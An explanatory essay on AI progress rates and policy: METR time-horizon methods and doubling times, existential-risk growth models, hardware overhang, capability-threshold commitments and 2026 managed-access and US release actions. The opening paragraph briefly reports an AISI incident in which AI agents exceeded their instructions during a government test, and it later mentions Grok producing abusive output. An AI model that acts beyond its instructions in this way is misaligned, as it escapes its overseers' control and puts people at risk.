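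AISI's incident supports this, since the agents were still in a government test. AISI concludes that harm may come from agents that exceed their instructions inside research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with open internet access is effectively already in use, and that a software maintainer's ordinary caution, the kind of outside defence they recommend, stopped the worst attempt. But according to AISI, the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, so that defence might not hold against a more capable agent.

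*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that adoption will be slow. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without a hospital purchase or a training course. It also describes how the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and produced abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

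The two sides are partly measuring different things. Surveys find rapid adoption when they count everyone who has used AI, but much less when they count working hours spent using it. The AI Futures Project regards hours as a poor guide to importance, because a single session with a chatbot could supply a government official with a set of tariff rates. That objection is fair for decisions by a few powerful people but weaker for the economy as a whole, where productivity depends on how millions of people spend their day. Sarma and colleagues also cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. That result is too old to describe current tools, but it is a reason for caution about surveys in which users report how much AI helps them.

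The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and already use their newest models in their own research. The group expects this to produce a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of its essay. Capabilities would then rise very quickly, regardless of how fast hospitals and law firms adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated research to increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden break, but notes that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

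It also denies that self-driving cars show a general limit on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show how much data present AI requires. If future systems learn from fewer examples, the loop could become much shorter. This argument is stronger for learning than for experiments. An AI that learns efficiently might need fewer drug trials, but it would still need some, and patients would take as long as before to respond.

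In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra suggests that the two camps are asking about different events. When AI replaces the last human job depends on the most cautious employers and the most heavily regulated professions, and could be decades away. She is concerned about the first place where AI has explosive consequences, especially through illegitimate uses, which regulation and customers' preferences won't hold back. That could be very close. Narayanan agreed that the world would face massive risks before full automation. He thought the world was in a good position on cyberattacks and a terrible one on pandemics, but that much of the pandemic risk would exist without AI.

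In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They apply the slow diffusion argument to jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools that anyone can download for free have found software flaws far faster than unaided people. Defenders benefited more, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again unless governments invest in protecting them, which they think the US government is not good at doing.

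Researchers could measure the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Narayanan told Cotra that evidence of a shift towards attackers as capabilities rise would convince him that there is a capability level at which developers should consider slowing down. He pointed to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems attacked and defended complex software in real time. It ended in 2016 and, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it.

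Cotra was most worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so that the outside world would see little change for a few years and then a great deal at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed that much of the learning has to happen through real use. But he agreed that his views would change substantially if AI systems inside these companies were quickly gaining broad authority, for example by leading teams and moving large sums of money. Amodei says that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code by early 2026, which is a step in that direction but well short of what Cotra described. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies keep the most informative records to themselves. Cotra and Narayanan both support measures to make the companies more open.

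### Whether faster progress shortens a dangerous period

Suppose the world is already in a dangerous state and better technology would end it. Slower progress then means more years of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this thought into a mathematical model. They define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces human welfare to about zero. The hazard rate is the risk of such a catastrophe per year, for a world that has survived so far. Adding up the hazard over all the years gives the total risk *X*, and the probability of survival is

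*S* = e^(−*X*).

When the total *X* is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe. If *X* is 0.1, the probability is about 9.5%. The gap widens as *X* grows, and if *X* is 1, the probability is about 63%.

State risk is the danger of spending time at a given level of technology. A world that can build nuclear weapons but can't reliably prevent their use faces some risk every year, even if nobody invents anything new. If the hazard is 1% a year and the world needs 50 years to reach a safer level, *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61%. Doubling the speed of progress cuts this to 25 years, which halves *X* and raises the chance of survival to about 78%. If technology stops for good while the hazard is above zero, the chance of survival falls toward zero over time.

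This argument assumes that a safer level can be reached. If the hazard never falls enough to keep its total over time finite, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and acceleration changes only when it happens. Faster progress can also raise near-term danger because the riskier levels arrive sooner. Someone who cares mostly about the next ten years may therefore want to slow down even if going faster is safer in the long run.

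State risk alone also leaves out the time that safety policy takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. After *t* years, the level of technology is (1 + *t*)^*k* and the policy factor is (1 + *t*)^(−2). If *k* is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, so the chance of survival is about 14%. If *k* is 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero. Faster growth has this effect in the example because policy doesn't speed up with technology. The same problem could arise if a government needs two years to pass a law however fast AI improves.

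The result is more favourable to speed if society chooses its safety policy well. In the model, people can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As they get richer, they buy more safety because they have more to lose from a catastrophe and extra consumption matters less to them. Expecting faster growth also encourages them to spend more on safety now, because they have a better future to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that accelerating technology would probably lower total existential risk or leave it unchanged if regulation is optimal. Congress's record on AI regulation is far from optimal, so this part of the model supports improving policy more than it supports speeding up AI.

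The comparison changes again if danger comes from making progress, as when a laboratory studies dangerous viruses or a company builds an AI system whose effects nobody can predict. This is transition risk, and it disappears when progress stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress *s* raised to a power, here called *b*:

hazard per year = *f* × *s*^*b*,

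where *f* reflects how dangerous the discoveries are at that level of technology. Now take a fixed stretch of progress of length *D*, with *f* constant for simplicity. At speed *s* it takes *D*/*s* years. Multiplying the yearly hazard by the number of years gives the total risk:

*X* = *f* × *s*^*b* × *D*/*s* = *f* × *D* × *s*^(*b* − 1).

The table shows the effect of doubling the speed. The row for *b* = 0 represents pure state risk, because the yearly hazard does not depend on speed.

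| *b* | Hazard per year | Years needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved | falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | halved | falls by 29% |
| 1 | doubles | halved | unchanged |
| 2 | quadruples | halved | doubles |

With *b* = 1, each discovery carries its own risk, so a hundred risky experiments are equally dangerous whether they take one year or two. If *b* is above 1, experiments are more dangerous together than one after another. This would be true if researchers learned from each experiment how to make the next one safer, or if people had trouble watching many at once. If *b* is below 1, the yearly hazard rises less than in proportion to speed, so faster progress lowers the total risk.

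Nobody has measured *b* for AI. The previous section's arguments about warning incidents and response times are reasons to put it above 1. If AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else, *b* could be closer to 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that even with *b* above 1, acceleration can lower total risk if the prospect of faster growth leads society to spend more on safety.

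The world may face both kinds of risk together. If *G* is the state risk of the whole stretch at today's speed, *F* is the transition risk at that speed, and *s* is the speed as a multiple of today's, then with *b* = 2 the total risk is *G*/*s* + *F* × *s*. This is lowest when *s* is the square root of *G*/*F*. If *G* is 0.04 and *F* is 0.01, the total is 0.05 today, falls to 0.04 at twice the speed and returns to 0.05 at four times. If the two values are swapped, the best speed is half of today's. These numbers are invented, but two people could accept the same model and still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, because someone who mainly fears pandemics and nuclear war, and hopes that AI will help prevent them, will choose a large *G*, while someone who mainly fears what the next AI systems might do will choose a large *F*.

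### Hardware that accumulates during a delay

Another argument for speed is that pausing AI development while the world keeps building chips would create a hardware overhang, a large stock of computing power that the best AI systems are not yet using. When development resumed, or someone found a better method, developers could put all of that hardware to work at once. Suppose the world's chips could run 1,000 copies of a new system today, and the supply doubles every year. After a three-year delay, the same system would start with 8,000 copies. According to the argument, it is safer to advance as fast as the hardware allows, so that the smartest systems always need a large share of it and change stays gradual.

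Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably kill everyone, reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. One of their reasons is that intelligence may have thresholds beyond which a small improvement has very large effects. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual from generation to generation, but far too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI system that needs a large part of the world's computing power might design better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster systems could soon follow. There is plenty of room for such gains, since a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city.

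They also argue that racing ahead may not prevent an overhang. If training a system takes more hardware than running it, developers can use that hardware to run many copies once training ends. A steady pace of chip-building and model releases would not remove this jump, because it comes from how developers train the models.

Their main objection is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and that building more systems sooner does not solve this. Some of the research has to happen in sequence, so more researchers or models can't fully replace extra years. In the model above, that is a reason to expect *b* to be greater than 1. But the overhang argument depends only on the claim that a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than a series of smaller ones, which is weaker than the claim that speed solves alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares respond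 mainly by doubting that the smaller steps would be small enough.

Sam Altman of OpenAI used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend moving quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an excuse, because Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would make any later overhang larger. His conduct is evidence about his motives, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. Whether a delay creates an overhang depends on what else stops. If companies stopped training new models but kept building data centres, the stock of hardware would grow and create an overhang. But a long pause would also remove much of the reason to build data centres. Better algorithms could have the same effect as more chips, since each chip could then run more copies of a model, so a pause meant to avoid an overhang would also have to slow research on algorithms.

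## How fast AI is improving and whether the trend will bend

Arguments for slowing AI down and for speeding it up both depend on an estimate of how fast it is improving, and most people who give a number take it from METR's chart of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The *New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip.

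### How METR computes a time horizon

The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of programming work that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 cover software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. In one 56-minute task, the model has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. A computer scores every answer.

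METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of experience on average. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and on the two sets of longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

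Next, each AI model attempts the tasks, usually several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. The time the model takes does not matter. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to them. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*).

The number *α* is larger for a more capable model, and *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A standard statistical procedure finds the values of *α* and *β* that best fit the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

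According to the curve, a model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.6 succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 23% of four-hour tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, which agrees with the paper's finding that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

Finally, METR plots the horizon of each record-setting model against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope of the best-fit line gives the doubling time.

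*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that a two-hour horizon means that a model can replace two hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, usually in much less time than a person would need. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could finish in two hours. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same models would have much shorter horizons if METR compared them with maintainers.

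### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024.

METR revised the estimate in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time on the old and new sets, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them. The first row of the new column still uses old estimates for pre-2023 models.

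| Trend measured since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The starting year affects the estimated pace of progress more than the choice of tasks does. A later start better reflects the current pace but leaves fewer models to fit the trend to, so one unusually good or bad model changes the slope more.

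Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 comes from the new tasks. Switching to the larger set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the larger set an improvement overall.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks and estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). They measured a horizon of 27 hours for the best public model. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 50 minutes in early 2025, it would have been less than seven hours by then. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the seven-month trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September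 2027.

Some people had expected an even sharper acceleration. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The post estimated that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days in 2025, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but without any very large jumps. The first model with a horizon above eight hours came about six months later.

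### Why the rate is better known than the level

METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, whereas the doubling time since 2023 is uncertain by only about 20%. Horizons are uncertain partly because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

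Many such errors don't affect the estimated growth rate. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. This is why doubling times moved by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who fail at a task would probably have needed longer to finish it, so counting only successful attempts underestimates the task's length.

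An error in measured task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more skilled participants had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need. Suppose the measured time is right for one-minute tasks, but tasks measured at 16 hours would take an ordinary professional 32. As models progress from the one-minute tasks to these longer ones, the measured horizon doubles 9.9 times and the true horizon 10.9 times, so the true doubling time is about 9% shorter than the measured one.

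Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined another assumption, that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight-line term in METR's formula with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose fairly steadily at most lengths but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's did on all 12 measures they tried.

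The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were in the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's estimates. But they see no reason why the fairly steady relation between task length and difficulty should continue beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest of the 228 tasks. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could make the horizon jump from a week to a month.

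For the kind of task METR uses, the rate of past progress is better known than the present level of capability. The current rate is less certain than the long-run rate because estimates of it depend on a few recent models and on the start date the analyst chooses for the trend line.

### Work that is hard to check

Much real work has no automatic score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the model is acting. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

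According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks in November and welcomed the move to more creative tests. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

In some fields, the time people need for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, so a time horizon means little. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relation between human time and AI difficulty, METR's own attempt to measure horizons for understanding video and another study covering a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside its main set of tasks, but with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several powers of ten.

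In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the chart is badly misleading about real work. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, requiring an 80% success rate. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data give about 12 minutes (133 times shorter) and Google's about 9 minutes (177 times shorter). Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

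Part of this gap probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's measured figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, the comparable figure is a little over five hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's. Some critics also say that certain internal tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly lower an 80% horizon, since even a perfect model would have none if more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible. Impossible requests would not explain slow growth as easily, unless their share was rising.

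The pace also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without this written reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). Under that restriction, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, whereas METR's November figure amounts to more than three doublings a year.

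### Other measures of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model gets more credit for doing well on a test that most others fail. Because the index is not tied to human working time, it can include many kinds of test, but its scores have no obvious everyday meaning. Scores rise by the same number of points each year when progress is steady, and by more when it accelerates.

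Epoch AI has found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all of which mainly test programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but had too little earlier data to rule it out. Developers have focused reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, so the acceleration may be narrower than it appears from the three measures.

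High scores on a broad index also do not guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index with roughly equal scores, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher.

METR has also measured progress inside Anthropic, using the company's own benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that these scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If each doubling of the time horizon adds the same number of points, that speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months. This is close to METR's November estimate, but the match may be a coincidence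 because the two comparisons cover different models and periods.

The true acceleration could be quite different. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and that METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

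Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the product down from 11.25. Tenfold yearly growth means doubling every 3.6 months. This is the same as METR's latest doubling time for horizons, but the match does not establish that horizons grow in proportion to effective compute.

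### The dispute over S-curves

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025.

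A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the 170 tasks, METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and GPT-5, released in August, at 138 minutes. The fitted curve therefore implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours.

The S-curve missed METR's horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A factor-of-two error on GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes is only a few minutes, while a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. An S-curve also has an extra number to adjust, so it can match a small set of points more easily.

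The paper also gives a reason to expect the trend to bend. It treats a model's capability as the product of its base ability and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. When one levels off while the other is taking off, the product can look like a single exponential. In this version, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Growth would then continue only if another breakthrough followed. Ge and colleagues also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were.

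New models passed the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. By November the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours. These results rule out a plateau at that ceiling, but growth may still depend on a series of breakthroughs. The horizon without written reasoning has kept doubling about once a year, which is some evidence that base ability did not level off in 2024. A recent slowdown could still be hard to see in a trend that goes back to 2019.

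In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives this paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place goes to forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off, and third to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed the decline in birth rates about to slow.

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, recommends predicting a bend in a trend from the process behind it. In an epidemic, for instance, a forecaster can estimate how many people are still susceptible. AI forecasters know what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them, but not why larger models keep getting better or whether that will stop. Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some frightening level should either explain what will stop it or accept a default such as Lindy's rule, under which a trend lasts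 about as long again as it already has.

Alexander chose his examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often people predict a plateau correctly. The airspeed record, which he cites himself, did plateau. Anyone who claims that the trend will reach a particular dangerous level also needs to explain why. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results. All four matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a more precise estimate of the doubling time will not settle which forecast is right.

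Even forecasters who expect exponential progress can underestimate it. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because she thought the recent pace might be faster. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would stay below about 40 hours. Then Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In early March, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

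By November it looked as though she had overcorrected. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 68 hours in November, two and a half times what METR found. Starting from 5.3 hours gives 30. Opus 4.6's true time horizon may therefore have been below the headline figure, nearer the bottom of its range, or METR's new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length.

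Cotra also questions whether time horizons will still make sense once they reach several weeks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is easy to divide. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubts this will work fully, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, but to the extent that it works, the trend could bend upwards.

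### What could slow growth

Spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. If it grows 2.5-fold each year, it will be almost 100 times higher after five years. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the subject expect that scaling can continue at the current rate for another few years.

If spending then stayed level while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, doubling every 5.5 months. If time horizons grew at the same rate, they would rise from 27 to 167 hours in a little over 14 months, compared with 9.5 months at today's pace. Growth would still be exponential, though slower. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

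Some of the recent acceleration may also be a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Raising its share from 1% to 50% gives it 50 times as much computing power even if the budget does not grow. After that, its share can at most double. Since the later stages of training already use at least as much computing power as pretraining, most of this gain may be over.

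Data is another possible limit. So far, researchers have found new ways to generate training data when the existing supply looked inadequate, but nobody knows how long they can continue. Reinforcement learning also takes more resources as the practice tasks get longer. A model can attempt many ten-minute tasks, and get feedback on each, with the computing power that one week-long task takes. Somebody also has to design the week-long tasks and a reliable way to score them.

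Progress could also remain fast only on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR's main chart would then keep rising even if AI improved slowly at choosing research directions or managing people, because the chart does not include that kind of work. Kwa and colleagues' results on messy tasks are evidence against such a split, and Naam's data from inside OpenAI are evidence for it, though June to October is a short period for estimating a rate. Even if the split were wide, some dangers would still grow at the faster pace. For example, developers or attackers can use automatic checking to train AI to carry out cyberattacks, because an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails.

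## Safety rules tied to capability levels and to pace

People who think present capabilities matter most will want rules that apply once AI can do a particular dangerous thing, while those who worry about pace will want rules that slow the arrival of new abilities. In practice the two kinds of rule overlap, because a capability rule is safe only if its designers allow for how fast AI is improving, and the best-known proposal for limiting pace in 2026 is a series of capability limits.

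### How a capability threshold works

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the usual form of these commitments, a design METR helped develop in 2023. A company names an ability it could not yet handle safely, chooses tests for it, and decides in advance which safeguards that ability would require. If a model gains that ability before the safeguards are ready, the company stops further capability development until they are.

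For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that crossed that threshold would have to refuse such requests reliably. The company would also need enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters and training the refusals away. For a model that can automate AI research, Painter suggests security that could hold off a foreign state, because it is hard to rule out any other ability in a system that improves itself. Up to 20 companies had promised to write such policies by February 2025.

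Painter, METR's policy director, likes these rules partly because people can support them without agreeing about the pace of AI. If dangerous abilities are decades away, the rules require nothing until then. They also give companies a reason to hire safety and security staff early, since missing safeguards could delay the next model.

Testing is the weak point of these rules. To show that a model is below a capability threshold, testers have to give it increasingly hard tasks until it fails, and they are running out of such tasks. METR spent months designing research problems that would take a specialist a full working day, but found that models already did about as well as people do in their first two hours. Painter expected that companies would increasingly have to argue that a model with a dangerous ability is safe because of their monitoring and controls.

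Thresholds also don't cover dangers that nobody has identified. Painter recalls that the first policies did not cover automated AI research, which later became one of the main reasons for strict security.

### The margin between tests

A model can pass a threshold between two tests, so the company has to act at some lower level, called the trigger here. Suppose danger begins at level *T*, the company tests every *i* months and it needs *r* months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger, the next test comes *i* months later, and the safeguards are ready *r* months after that. If the level doubles every *d* months, the trigger can be no higher than

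*T* / 2^((*i* + *r*)/*d*).

The table gives the highest safe trigger for the older doubling time and the recent one, assuming that a danger begins at a time horizon of 167 hours (again an invented threshold) and that safeguards take three months.

| Time between tests | Trigger if the doubling time is 7 months | Trigger if it is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 68 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 92 hours | 53 hours |
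| 1 month | 112 hours | 77 hours |
| Continuous monitoring | 124 hours | 94 hours |

If the company tests every six months and the recent doubling time holds, it has to act when the measured horizon reaches about 30 hours, just above the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026. If measured horizons are too low by a factor of 2.3, the trigger falls to 13 hours, which public models have already passed.

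If a company set its trigger at 68 hours because it expected the older pace, but progress followed the newer one, the horizon could grow to almost 390 hours during the nine months of testing and preparation. That is more than twice the dangerous level. So although the rule was supposed to work without a forecast of pace, choosing the size of its margin requires one.

Testing every new model, instead of testing on fixed dates, means no model has to wait for the next test, but capabilities can still jump from one model to the next. The measured horizon grew by a factor of about 2.25 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a factor of 1.6. Part of the jump may be measurement error, but a company can't know that when it has to decide.

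### Managed access and the 2026 US actions

Under managed access, a company lets selected defenders use a dangerous model before the public can. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, to a small group that included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI offered qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) connects both programmes to the adaptation buffer, since they give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

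By one estimate, models anyone can download trail the frontier by about eight months, which limits defenders' head start even if every leading company restricts access. Defenders spend much of that time on repairs. AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and operators have to test each fix because a bad one can do damage itself, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at airports in 2024. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow almost fivefold in eight months, so defenders may face the next generation of attacks while they are still repairing flaws exposed by the last one.

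Ee and Kraprayoon's main complaint is that the first partners were already among the best-defended organisations in the world. Hospitals, water companies and ports have old systems and few security staff, so access to a model does little for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for tools that work in such places and send engineers to install them. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals. They cite China's "zero Covid" policy as a warning. It gave the country about two years of relative normality, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, the available vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

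Managed access also has drawbacks. It delays useful products and makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims about its own model.

The US government also began to intervene in releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls this a licensing system in practice.

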